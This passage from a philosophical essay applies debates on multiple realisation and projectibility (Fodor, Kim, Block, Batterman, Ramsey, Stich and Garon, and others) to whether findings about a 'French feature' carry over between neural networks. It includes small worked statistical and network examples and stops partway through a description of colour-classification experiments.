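Someone with records of every network ever trained would be in the same position as Fodor's econophysicist. They could correctly list all the French directions and thresholds, but they couldn't use the list to work out which direction to try in a network that finishes training tomorrow.

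Still, the entries on the list for French have more in common than wampum and cheques do physically. Each entry is a direction and a threshold, and a single procedure might find them all, such as looking for the direction that best separates French from other text. If the entries turn out to be variants of one lower-level kind, the candidate law doesn't need Fodor's defence.

It also matters how researchers decide which directions count as realisers of a feature. Fodor requires the realisers of a psychological state to share the properties psychologists use to classify that state, which might be its effects on behaviour. But if researchers called a direction "French" only when activating it promoted French words, the candidate law would be true by definition. They can avoid this by choosing directions on other grounds, such as their activity on French text, and testing their effects afterwards.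 Directions can fail this test, as many of the latents that Wong and colleagues found active on a language's text do.

Requiring that the network use the feature creates a milder form of the same problem, because promoting French words is one way of using it. To address this, a researcher could show that the network uses the feature in one task, such as naming the language of a passage, and then test the law on another, such as continuing the passage.

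### Why the law has exceptions

Hardly anyone thinks that the laws of psychology hold without exception. This is a problem for the strict model of reduction, because a law derived from exceptionless bridge laws and exceptionless laws of physics can't have exceptions either. Fodor's list allows for exceptions. Suppose one realiser of $S_1$, which he calls $P'$, has no lawful connection to any realiser of $S_2$. The special-science law then fails whenever $P'$ is the realiser, although no law of physics fails.

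We could remove the exceptions by dividing our kinds more finely. But if economists recognised a separate kind of money for each physical form, Gresham's law would become a long list of what happens with each form instead of a generalisation. Fodor thinks special scientists accept exceptions to keep their kinds general, and expect the lower-level science to explain those exceptions.

Interference between overlapping features fits this account well. In the pentagon network, the activation vector for features 1 and 3 together produced an output for feature 2 and none for feature 1. This vector is a $P'$ for the rule "if feature 1 is present, the network outputs it". The network's arithmetic is exceptionless and fully explains why the rule has exceptions.

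A stricter definition of the realiser can remove the exception from one generalisation, but only by moving it to another. In the pentagon with a bias of −0.309, we might count feature 1 as active only when $w_1 \cdot h$ exceeds 0.309. When features 1 and 3 are present together, $w_1 \cdot h$ is only 0.191, so feature 1 counts as inactive, and the rule "if feature 1 is active, the network reports it" still holds. But the rule "if feature 1 is present, it becomes active" now has an exception.

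The French law can also have exceptions within a single network, even when the reading is well above the threshold. The reading $w_i \cdot h_i$ is a single number, but later layers also respond to the rest of the activation vector. Another active feature may cancel the French feature's effect, either because a later unit takes a mixture of the two as input or because a request for an English translation has just appeared in the text. In Fodor's scheme, each realiser either leads by law to the effect or doesn't. "Reading above threshold in network $i$" is too coarse for that, so we would have to divide it into smaller regions of activation space, some of which lead to more French words and some of which do not.

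Fodor explains how a law can have exceptions, but not how many it can have before it stops being a law. John Earman and John Roberts argue that nobody has acceptably explained how laws hedged with "other things being equal" avoid being trivial. They would prefer to understand the special sciences without such laws.

This charge doesn't apply to the pentagon's hedge, because we can tell from the angles in advance which combinations will fail. But the angles between a French direction and its neighbours may differ from network to network, so the only clause the networks share is something like "unless overlapping features interfere". That clause has content only if measured overlaps predict the failures in each new network.

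### What the argument takes for granted

Fodor rejects the inference from "these realisers have nothing physical in common" to "there is no law about what they realise". His scheme blocks the inference by showing how such a law could be true, but it doesn't show that any particular domain has one. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, repeat the philosopher Michael Devitt's example of a "grugru", defined as anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor. Grugrus have varied realisers, and nobody expects to find laws about them. The unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars may be a similar case.

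Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, observe that Fodor asserts his main premises with little argument. Fodor claims that we can often make interesting generalisations about physically dissimilar events, that physical similarity is often irrelevant to whether these generalisations are true and how well evidence confirms them, and that the special sciences are full of such generalisations. He calls these claims obvious, and his main evidence is Gresham's law, which he asks the reader to suppose is true.

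Polger and Shapiro think that Fodor's example of Gresham's law counts against him. Old coins wear down, and dishonest people shave metal off new ones, so people spend the light coins and save the heavy ones. On their account, the law concerns precisely the situations in which the physical make-up of money matters.

Todorović and Bregant go further and doubt that the law holds for anything except metal. They describe how the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint in the 1390s near one run by her rival, the Count of Flanders, and issued coins that looked almost the same as his but contained slightly less metal. An expert could melt down the Count's coins, recast them as the lighter ones and keep the leftover metal, which nobody could do with shells or cheques. If Todorović and Bregant are right, Gresham's law has only one kind of realiser, so it is not an example of multiple realisation.

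That conclusion depends on a narrow reading of the law. Polger and Shapiro mention a broader reading that also covers people who hold US dollars because they expect other currencies to lose value, which doesn't involve melting. But the criticism does show that we can't tell from a law's wording how far it extends. The term "monetary exchange" includes cheques, but we need economic research to find out whether Gresham's law applies to them. Similarly, the wording of the French law covers every network with a French feature, but the law might only hold in networks that share some further property, such as a residual stream.

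Polger and Shapiro also point out something odd in Fodor's reasoning. If it makes no difference to a special-science law whether the things it covers have something physical in common, then multiple realisation can't be what makes the law legitimate. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to test a candidate law itself to support it. Finding very different realisers of French in two networks would not support the law, and finding similar ones would not undermine it.

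Fodor admits a further weakness in his account, a circularity that he doesn't know how to escape. He would like to say that the kinds of a science are whatever its laws are about, but he also holds that a generalisation is lawlike only if its predicates pick out kinds. We therefore can't use the French law to show that the French feature is a kind and then defend the law on the ground that the feature is a kind. Jaegwon Kim exploits the same weakness in his best-known objection, where he asks why a predicate that coincides with a mere list should support induction any better than the list does. We need independent evidence, and the most direct would be successful predictions about networks that weren't used to formulate the law.

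Some philosophers reject Fodor's assumption. Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, argues that there are no laws outside fundamental physics, and that this is not a defect in the other sciences. Someone who agrees with Kim can still ask whether a finding about French in twenty networks is likely to hold in the twenty-first. That question matters more to interpretability researchers than whether the finding should be called a law.

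Even if the law holds, Fodor's argument doesn't explain why such different realisers should all produce the same effect. Loewer (2009) had pressed this problem in *Why is there anything except physics?*, asking how the particles that make up an economy could "know" that they have to enforce Gresham's law, and Callender and Cohen take it up. For language models, training is an obvious candidate explanation. It reduces the loss on text in which French words mostly follow French words, so it favours any internal state that makes this prediction, whatever the state's coordinates. But on this explanation, we should expect the law only in networks whose training rewarded the connection. A network trained solely to translate French into English might represent French well and never promote a French word.

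### Can researchers ignore the implementation?

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Psychology has ontological autonomy if its kinds are not identical with kinds at the level of implementation. It has methodological autonomy if researchers can and should study the mind without studying the brain. McGrath and Russin accept that multiple realisation supports ontological autonomy, but they deny that methodological autonomy follows. On their account, someone who concludes that anyone interested in features can ignore the details of how networks realise them is confusing the two.

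In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made an influential case for disregarding the neural level of description in cognitive psychology. Connectionists had proposed neural networks as an alternative to classical theories, on which thinking consists of operations on structured, sentence-like symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sums up Fodor and Pylyshyn's response as a dilemma. If networks merely associate unstructured representations, they can't account for much of cognition. If they process structured representations, they only implement the classical theory and add nothing to it at the cognitive level. Fodor and Pylyshyn also wrote that it is "no use at all" to a cognitive psychologist to learn that an organism's neurological or molecular states form a connectionist network, because its representational states might still be organised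 classically.

This still leaves room for interpretability. Fodor and Pylyshyn count any level at which states encode properties of the world as a cognitive level, so a network's French feature belongs to the cognitive level as much as a human belief does. They set aside how the network carries the feature, and remark in a footnote that it will usually matter little for their purposes whether a single unit or a population of units does the encoding.

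McGrath and Russin reply with the example of chess. People play it with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand and on computers, so nobody can define a pawn by its material or shape. A student of chess strategy can ignore the pieces' physical properties, but only because she already knows the rules. Someone who had to work out the rules by watching would benefit from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, since this suggests that they move in the same way. This clue is useful even though a set of coconuts might not provide it.

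Interpretability researchers are like the observer who doesn't know the rules. They have no list of the features a network uses, and their first guesses can be wrong. One such guess was that the Othello network represents pieces as black or white. Nanda corrected it by examining the network's activations. If we accepted methodological autonomy, we would ignore those details.

Fodor thought that even if brains were on the outside, where we could look at them, we wouldn't know what to look for without a psychological theory to classify what we saw. Neural networks come close to this imagined case. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation, but they still need terms such as "French feature" to make sense of the numbers, and they also use the numbers to correct those terms.

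McGrath and Russin argue that the charge of "mere implementation" relies on an ambiguity. In a strict sense, a system implements a theory only if it follows a complete specification written beforehand, as a chess program follows the rules of chess. In a looser sense, it implements a concept that theorists have only partly specified, such as "compositionality", and the details of the implementation may show that the concept needs revising. "French feature" is also only partly specified. It leaves open whether a name like "Marseille" should activate the feature in an English sentence, and studying how networks process such names may lead researchers to split the concept in two.

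Soon after Fodor and Pylyshyn's article appeared, Chater and Oaksford (1990) argued in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that even if we can specify a program formally without mentioning the machine that runs it, the machine still affects the program's speed and reliability, and what happens when parts of the machine break. For example, if a system stores similar words as similar patterns of activity, damage tends to turn a word into a related one, such as "apricot" in place of another fruit. If the patterns are arbitrary, damage causes outright failure. Two systems may therefore fit the same higher-level description when they work properly but make quite different errors when they malfunction.

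The implementation may be irrelevant to whether a special-science law is true, but on Fodor's view it explains where the law fails. He also wrote in 1974 that the main purpose of reduction is to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. A researcher who ignored directions and the angles between them could state the French law but couldn't predict its exceptions, and the law's hedge would be open to Earman and Roberts's charge of triviality.

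McGrath and Russin argue only that details of implementation can inform higher-level theories. They don't claim that theorists must always use these details, and they allow that other arguments might favour a purely top-down approach. They also find the opposite mistake in a 1999 article by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, who reasoned that multiple realisation would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology, and that because neuroscience is plainly relevant, mental states are not multiply realised. The same reasoning would be wrong for networks. If studying the French direction in one model helps researchers to find it in another, that alone doesn't show that the two models realise the feature in the same way.

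## Do varied realisers make induction about a feature unsafe?

Even if Fodor is right that a law can hold across very different realisers, evidence for the law may not carry over from one realiser to another. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues that it won't if the realisers are as varied as Fodor supposes.

### Jadeite and nephrite

"Jade" is the name of two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. "Jade is green" looks like a well-confirmed law. It also supports counterfactuals, because jadeite and nephrite are each green by law, so anything that was either mineral would be green. But suppose someone rechecks the records and finds that every piece was jadeite. Each piece is still an instance of "jade is green", but the pieces support only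 "jadeite is green", because they are not evidence about nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade" is not projectible.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, uses a medical example to explain why counting instances isn't enough. Suppose ibuprofen has helped all 50,000 arthritis patients on record. Every one of them also "has arthritis or lupus". If that predicate were projectible, the records would strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus, which entails that it helps people with lupus. Yet the records contain no information about people with lupus. The same reasoning would support the conclusion that ibuprofen helps people with any other disease.

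A category can support induction even if it can be described using "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, and green African emeralds still give us reason to expect other emeralds to be green. Kim's explanation is that emeralds from different places are similar in the ways that matter, whereas we have no such reason to group jadeite with nephrite. French directions in two networks might be similar in the ways that matter, like emeralds from two continents, or they might differ as jadeite and nephrite do.

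Kim thinks that psychological states with varied realisers are like jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. This is true of humans because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it of Martians with completely different wiring just because it is true of us. Kim's premise is that psychological regularities hold because of regularities among the realisers. This is hard to dispute for neural networks, since an active French feature affects the output only through the arithmetic that later layers perform on the activation vector.

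This creates a dilemma for anyone who believes in multiply realised kinds. In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf discusses Lawrence Shapiro's corkscrew version. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew both remove corks. If they do it by different causal means, they are two kinds, not two realisers of one kind. If they do it by the same means, they are one kind with only one realiser. Similarly, if the realisers of the French feature in two networks differ causally, what we learn about one doesn't project to the other. If they don't differ causally, the feature may be reducible to a single lower-level kind.

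Fodor, who was defending the independence of the special sciences, would not welcome reducibility, but it would help interpretability researchers. A method that found the French direction in one network might then find it in all of them. Only causal differences threaten induction, and Kim's argument shows what follows if networks differ causally, but not that they do.

Even then, Kim allows induction within narrower groups. He expects "local reductions", in which scientists derive a species' psychology from its physical make-up. He thinks human psychology is possible because of the "fortunate fact" that humans are physically alike in most of the ways that matter to it. If they weren't, each theory might cover too few individuals to be worth having. Block's extreme example is "Ned-pain-now", a kind that includes only his own pain at one moment. The equivalent for networks would be a separate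 theory of the French feature for each training seed.

### Twenty seeds of one design

Suppose researchers train networks of one design on one body of text, using 20 randomly chosen seeds, and find that the French law holds in all 20. Let $p$ be the share of all possible seeds for which it holds. The probability of 20 successes in a row is $p^{20}$, which is below 5% whenever $p$ is less than

$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.861$$

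This is the one-sided 95% lower bound for $p$, so the result is compatible with a law that fails for about one seed in seven. Raising the bound to 0.95 takes 59 successes without a failure, and raising it to 0.99 takes 299.

These bounds apply only to the population from which the researchers drew their seeds. For a second design, the share of networks in which the law holds could still be anything from 0 to 1. If designs A and B are equally common, the lower bound for the combined population is only 0.43, because the law might hold in no networks of design B. The researchers would do better to train ten networks of each design. If the law held in all of them, the bound for each design would be 0.74, which is weaker than before for design A but provides evidence about design B too.

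A random sample from a mixed population can also miss a minority. If a tenth of the networks realise French in some other way, and the law fails in all of them, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Released language models aren't even a random sample. Developers copy one another's designs and train on much of the same web text, so ten models that agree may amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

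### Fodor on open lists

Fodor replied to Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). According to Block, Fodor argues there that jade is a poor comparison for pain. Jade is a "closed" disjunction, because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could be jade. Pain is "open", because a silicon creature could feel pain even if none exists. Features are open in the same way, because a network with a design not yet invented could be trained on French and learn a feature for it.

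Block thinks this distinction helps Kim. If pain goes together with an endless list of realisers, and such a list looks even less projectible than "jadeite or nephrite", then pain looks less projectible too. An open list at least rules out confirming a law in the crudest way, by checking every case.

Loewer reports that Fodor also thinks confirmation depends on which predicates we use, even when two predicates must be true of exactly the same things. On this view, "French feature" could be projectible even if the list of French directions and thresholds is not. Block points out a related gap in Kim's argument. Someone who doesn't know that two predicates coincide may be justified in projecting one and not the other, so Kim needs an objective kind of evidential support that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Block grants him this for the sake of argument.

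If Fodor is right, "French feature" could still be projectible. But people who didn't know that jade is two minerals also had reason to project from one piece to the next, and their evidence was weaker than it seemed, because a predicate can look natural and still group unlike things together. For Fodor's reply to succeed, generalisations that researchers found about features in trained networks of one design would need a record of holding in other designs more often than generalisations about arbitrary groupings, such as "French in Pythia or cats in InceptionV1".

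Fodor doesn't explain why such a track record should exist. Loewer quotes him asking, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" and admitting that he doesn't know.

### Selection and the limits on design

Block accepts much of Kim's argument but doubts that the realisers of a complex state will ever be completely unlike one another. His reason is what he calls the "Disney Principle", that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. In Disney films teacups think and talk, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup. Selection, learning and deliberate design work within these limits. Eyes, for example, have evolved more than once, but every eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

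On this view, a kind can be projectible for some properties and hardly at all for others. We can be confident that the next pen we pick up won't dissolve in ink, because designers make sure of it, but there are no deep scientific laws of pens. Block distinguishes "D properties", which come from selection or design working within natural limits, from "realization properties", which are peculiarities of one way of building the thing. His example of a realization property comes from pilots in the Second World War. In unpressurised planes, air expanding in their sinuses made some of them feel pain from old dental work again, but only if the work had been done without a local anaesthetic. We have little reason to expect this in creatures whose pain works differently. Block thinks the question of whether a psychological property is a kind nearly always has the answer "Yes and no, to various degrees."

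Block's main example of a D property comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people extend a response from one stimulus to similar ones. The probability of extending it falls exponentially with distance in an abstract similarity space, both for pigeons judging colours and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build in the same curve, given a few simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. Block therefore expects to find it in any evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

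Weiskopf describes a case in which different mechanisms share a less obvious property. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both see Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The usual explanation is lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor dampens the signals of its neighbours. A nearly random tangle of nerve fibres does this in the crab's compound eye, while mammals use specialised cells in a neatly layered retina and a different chemical messenger. Vision scientists still dispute whether lateral inhibition fully explains Mach bands, but it occurs in both kinds of eye. The definition of an eye doesn't include seeing Mach bands, so this is a discovery about eyes with different realisers. Engineers have also built lateral inhibition into silicon chips, but drugs that block chemical messengers would have no effect on those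 chips, so generalisations about such drugs wouldn't extend to them.

A training objective is a plausible counterpart of selection. But the prediction loss depends only on outputs, so a low loss on French text guarantees only good predictions. Block makes the same point about evolution, which he says selects a language-learning mechanism for doing its job, regardless of its deep scientific nature. A researcher can also predict that a well-trained model will continue French text in French without looking inside it, just as Shepard's curve follows from a thought experiment.

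The French law also claims that one internal state represents French and promotes French words. A network could conceivably predict French just as well with thousands of narrow associations, each linking a few words to their likely successors, and no state for French in general. Block's reply supports the French law only if some limit makes that alternative difficult or unlikely. The number of units might be such a limit, if one shared state takes up less room than thousands of associations. But this limit loosens as networks grow, so a regularity that depends on it might weaken too.

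The French units that Gurnee and colleagues studied fit Block's distinction quite well. Silencing them had an effect in the same direction in the small and large Pythia models, but the size of the effect differed. This compares only two networks, and French may be spread over more units in the larger one.

### How much one design tells us about another

Block also disputes Kim's verdict on jade. He thinks a million green pieces of jadeite give us some reason to expect nephrite to be green, because the two stones look alike and there are only so many ways to make a stone with that look.

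Suppose that, before any tests, we consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for each of two designs. Let $c$ be the probability that whatever makes the law hold or fail is common to both designs, so that they have the same success rate. Otherwise their rates are unrelated. After $n$ successes in $n$ seeds of design A, the probability that the law holds in the first network of design B is

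$$c \cdot \frac{n+1}{n+2} + (1-c)\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

| Probability of a common cause ($c$) | After 20 of 20 seeds of design A | After 40 of 40 seeds of design A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Testing twenty more seeds of design A barely changes what we should expect of design B. It leaves $c$ unchanged, because successes in design A are equally likely whether or not design B shares the cause. A single test of design B is far more informative. If $c$ starts at 0.5, one success raises it to 0.66, and one failure lowers it to 0.08.

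Kim's view of humans and Martians corresponds to a $c$ close to zero. Block thinks $c$ is usually higher, and varies between properties. He admits that we don't know how strongly nature limits the ways to make a mind, and so we don't know how wrong Kim is. Researchers can estimate $c$ for networks by testing the law in a second design, or by working out what causes it to hold in the first design and checking whether the second has the same cause.

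### Explaining why the details don't matter

Loewer argues that there must be some such cause at the lower level. He imagines two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and laws, but only one also has an irreducible law of economics, such as Gresham's law. Money behaves identically in both worlds. The same things would happen in both if a government issued bad coins, so economists in both can give the same explanations. Loewer also compares two scientists who draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, but only one believes such laws are irreducible. Their predictions are equally successful, because the extra law makes no difference to anything either could observe.

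Loewer's argument applies easily to networks. If we copy every weight of a language model onto a second machine and give both copies the same inputs, all their outputs and ablation results will match, apart from rounding errors. Adding an irreducible law about French to one machine would change nothing. So if the French law holds in many networks, facts about their data, design and training must make it hold. Researchers can have evidence for the law without knowing those facts, just as biologists can have evidence for Mendel's laws without knowing how physics produces them. But the argument doesn't show whether the relevant facts are the same in different designs. Loewer looks to statistical physics for the beginnings of an explanation of how such regularities arise.

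Robert Batterman (2000) had already taken up this idea in *Multiple Realizability and Universality*. Physicists use "universality" for cases in which very different materials behave in the same way. At a certain temperature $T_c$ and pressure, the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. Just below that temperature, the difference in density between them follows the rule

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapour}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}$$

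The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.33 for fluids made of quite different molecules, and the magnetisation of certain magnets follows the same rule with the same exponent. Physicists explain this by repeatedly averaging over small regions and redescribing the material on a larger scale. Most of the differences between the molecules shrink at each step, until the materials have the same description. A few properties remain, such as the number of spatial dimensions, and these determine the exponent.

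Adding up random numbers has a similar effect. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. If we add $n$ independent numbers from the same distribution, the skewness of the sum is the original skewness divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A distribution with a skewness of 2 gives sums with a skewness of 0.2 when $n$ is 100, and 0.02 when $n$ is 10,000. As $n$ grows, distributions with very different shapes all produce the same bell curve, though its centre and width still depend on the mean and variance of the original numbers. This can fail, for example, if the numbers strongly depend on one another.

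This answers Kim better than a long record of successes would, because it explains why evidence from one realiser bears on another. If physicists can prove that the differences between two fluids have no effect on $\beta$, they can measure it in one fluid to learn its value in the other. For this purpose the fluids are like African and non-African emeralds, however different their molecules are.

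Some details of neural networks are provably irrelevant in the same sense. If we renumber the units of a layer and rearrange their incoming and outgoing weights to match, the network computes exactly the same outputs. The network that stored five features in a pentagon also gave the same outputs after a rotation. Two French directions that differ only in these ways pose no problem for induction. But networks trained from different seeds can differ by more than a renumbering or a rotation, and networks of different designs may not have the same number of units.

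To extend Batterman's answer to the French law, researchers would have to show that training makes these larger differences irrelevant too, and say which facts remain relevant. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, one relevant fact was the sparsity of the inputs, which affected how many features the networks stored. A French feature might similarly depend on how often French appears in the training text, and how often it appears together with other languages. Differences in design could then matter for some generalisations about French but not for others. For example, a researcher might be able to ignore a network's design when predicting whether activating its French feature promotes French words, but not when predicting which other features will interfere with it. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, likewise treats the independence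 of higher-level sciences as a matter of degree.

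## Do networks that store the same information have anything else in common?

Kim's objection would lose most of its force if networks that represent the same thing also shared some lower-level property that explained the effects of representing it. In the 1990s, philosophers and cognitive scientists began to argue about whether trained networks share such a property. The networks they discussed had only a handful of units.

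### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network, Network A, to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" are true. They encoded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for each of ten true sentences and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. They then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

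They argued that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs in the everyday sense, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. They didn't claim that memory does work like this.

We ordinarily think of each belief as a separate state that can affect a person's reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Inspector Clouseau might conclude that the butler is lying from his belief that the village hotel is closed or from his belief that the morning train no longer runs, and which belief he used is a factual question. In Network A, nearly every weight helps to store many propositions, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped to produce an answer.

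Ramsey and colleagues' second argument is about projectibility. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights differ throughout, and a network trained on a few more or fewer sentences would differ from both. According to common sense, people who believe that dogs have fur are a psychological kind, about which we can make lawlike generalisations. But Ramsey and colleagues write that, in connectionist terms, the networks that store this information are "simply a chaotically disjunctive set", with no projectible features in common.

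Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting this way of making the point, although he had argued in 1974 that a kind can have laws even if its realisers have nothing physical in common. The difference is that they treat the network as a psychological theory in its own right. Fodor would expect a network's weights to form no kind if the network only implements a psychology of beliefs. But if the network theory replaces that psychology, no higher level remains at which beliefs could be a kind.

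### What the different weights show

A difference in weights is weak evidence that two networks work differently. Suppose Network A's units use the standard logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and satisfies $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. We can list the four hidden units in any of 24 orders. For each unit, we can also reverse the signs of its bias, its incoming weights and its outgoing weight, then adjust the output unit's bias to compensate. This gives $24 \times 2^4 = 384$ different tables of weights that all produce the same answers. Ramsey and colleagues compared one network of each kind, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the seventeenth proposition and how much to arbitrary differences like these.

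Their input codes also suggest that the two networks might have something in common. The table gives the number of ones in the last eight digits of each sentence's code.

| Animal | True sentences | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cats | 4 or 6 | 2 |
| Fish | 2 or 3 | 4 or 6 |

A network could judge all seventeen sentences correctly by counting these digits and checking whether the animal is a fish. The rule also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Network A judged correctly without having seen them in training. This doesn't show that Network A uses the rule. To find out, a researcher could put meaningless strings of digits after the code for dogs and see whether the network answers "true" when a string contains four ones and "false" when it contains two.

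If both networks did use the rule, they would have two projectible features in common, but neither would have a separate state for "Dogs have fur". One of the two arguments can therefore fail while the other holds, because networks may share features that support generalisations even if those features don't match the beliefs that common sense would attribute to them. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that the networks encode each proposition separately in a way nobody has yet noticed, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their case. They think it is up to their critics to show that one is likely.

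### Regions of weight space

Paul Smolensky replied in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), where he looked for projectible predicates in the space of a network's activations and the space of its weights. Network A can illustrate what a predicate in weight space might look like. If $x$ is the code for a sentence, the output is

$$y(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{4} v_k\,\sigma(c_k + w_k \cdot x)\Big)$$

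where $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit $k$, and $b$ and $c_k$ are biases. The network has 73 weights and biases in total, so we can think of it as a point in a 73-dimensional space. The networks that store "Dogs have fur" are the points for which $y(x)$ is above 0.9 when $x$ is the code for that sentence. This condition is stated entirely in connectionist terms, and it covers both Network A and Network B.

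So far, the condition these networks share only restates that they give the right answer. To be projectible, it must also let us infer something else about them. It does so for networks without hidden units, where the condition is that $b + w \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold. If two such networks meet this condition, so does a third whose weights and bias are the averages of theirs. We can therefore predict what the third network stores without testing it.

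No network of this simpler kind can store all sixteen sentences. Such a network scores a sentence by adding the bias, a contribution from the animal and a contribution from what the animal is said to have. So the scores for "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have fins" must add up to the same total as the scores for "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have legs". But storing these sentences requires high scores for the first two, which are true, and low scores for the last two, which are false, so the totals can't be equal.

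Network A needs its hidden units to get around this, and the prediction about averages fails for networks with hidden units. If we average Network A with the version in which we reversed the signs for all four hidden units, their weights cancel out. The averaged network gives every sentence the same output, although the two original networks gave identical, correct answers. A predicate such as "stores that dogs have fur" may therefore support a generalisation in one architecture but not in another.

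### Distributed but separate

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel disputed both arguments in 1994. They presented a model in which they claimed distributed representations have separate causal roles. Ramsey replied that no part of the model is both truly distributed and causally separate. But he was more inclined to agree with them about projectibility, and revised what he thought the original paper should have said.

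Representations in a network's activations can be distributed across the same units and still be separate, in that one can be changed without changing the other. In a layer of four units, the directions $v = (½, ½, ½, ½)$ and $u = (½, -½, ½, -½)$ each involve every unit. The activation vector $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ has a component of 1 along both. Removing its component along $v$ leaves $(½, -½, ½, -½)$, which has a component of 0 along $v$ and still has a component of 1 along $u$. This changes the activation of every unit but only one of the two representations. The separation is exact only because the directions are perpendicular, and the example doesn't show that a network's stored knowledge can be separated as neatly as its activations.

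Andy Clark also argued that a particular belief can have effects even if a network stores many beliefs in the same weights. Stich discusses this view, Clark's "dog-legged realism", in a reply to him. *Connectionist minds* (Clark, 1995) uses cluster analysis, which describes a network by how it groups its inputs instead of by its weights. A researcher records the hidden-layer activations for each input, joins the closest ones, then keeps joining the resulting groups until all the inputs form a single tree. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did this with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its tree put the hard "c" next to "k" and, at the highest level, separated vowels from consonants. Two networks with quite different weights could produce similar trees, so the tree may be what they have in common.

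Goldsmith (1998) defends this way of describing networks more generally. He argues that the theoretical terms of connectionist models are more abstract descriptions of the networks' functional properties, rather than nodes and connections. If he is right, Ramsey and colleagues used the wrong vocabulary to look for a kind.

But a sensible-looking tree may reflect the data more than the network. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered such analyses in light of work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had derived linguistically meaningful categories from the statistics of text. If simple statistics already group nouns with nouns, we learn little about how the network produces its output by finding the same groups in a hidden layer.

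Ramsey and colleagues report an early objection to their argument, from Garrison Cottrell among others, that the pattern of hidden activations for a sentence could itself be the separate code. In Network A, the pattern for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12). They answered that a belief lasts for years, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. You have probably believed for a long time that kangaroos are marsupials, even if you haven't thought about it today. Their answer may work for beliefs, but it doesn't apply to learned features, since a feature for French is supposed to be active on some inputs and inactive on others.

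### Comparing positions in different spaces

Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a network's state space, and that two concepts are similar in content if their positions are similar. In his simplified example, the position of a face in the space depends on properties such as the width of its nose. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore look back on their dispute with him, which began in 1992. They originally objected that two positions are comparable only if they lie in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. They argued that deciding whether two dimensions have the same meaning is the same problem as deciding whether two concepts do.

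Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we don't need to match the dimensions, because we can compare the distances between positions within each network. They expanded this work into an article in 2000. Their method starts by giving the same $m$ inputs to both networks. If $X_i$ is the first network's hidden activation vector for input $i$, and $Y_i$ is the second's, they compute

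$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert X_i - X_j \rVert, \qquad d^Y_{ij} = \lVert Y_i - Y_j \rVert$$

for all $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of inputs, and then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose a network with one hidden unit puts red, yellow and blue at 0, 1 and 3, and a network with two hidden units puts them at (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 4.8). The distances are 1, 3 and 2 in the first network and 2, 6 and 4 in the second, so the correlation is exactly 1. The method also gives a correlation of 1 between any two of the 384 versions of Network A, because reordering the hidden units or reversing their signs leaves the distances unchanged.

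They tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of measurements of light at different wavelengths, which they encoded in four ways:

- The "real" encoding gave the network twelve numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the twelve numbers as eight binary digits.
- The "gaussian" encoding represented each number as a bump of activity across five units.
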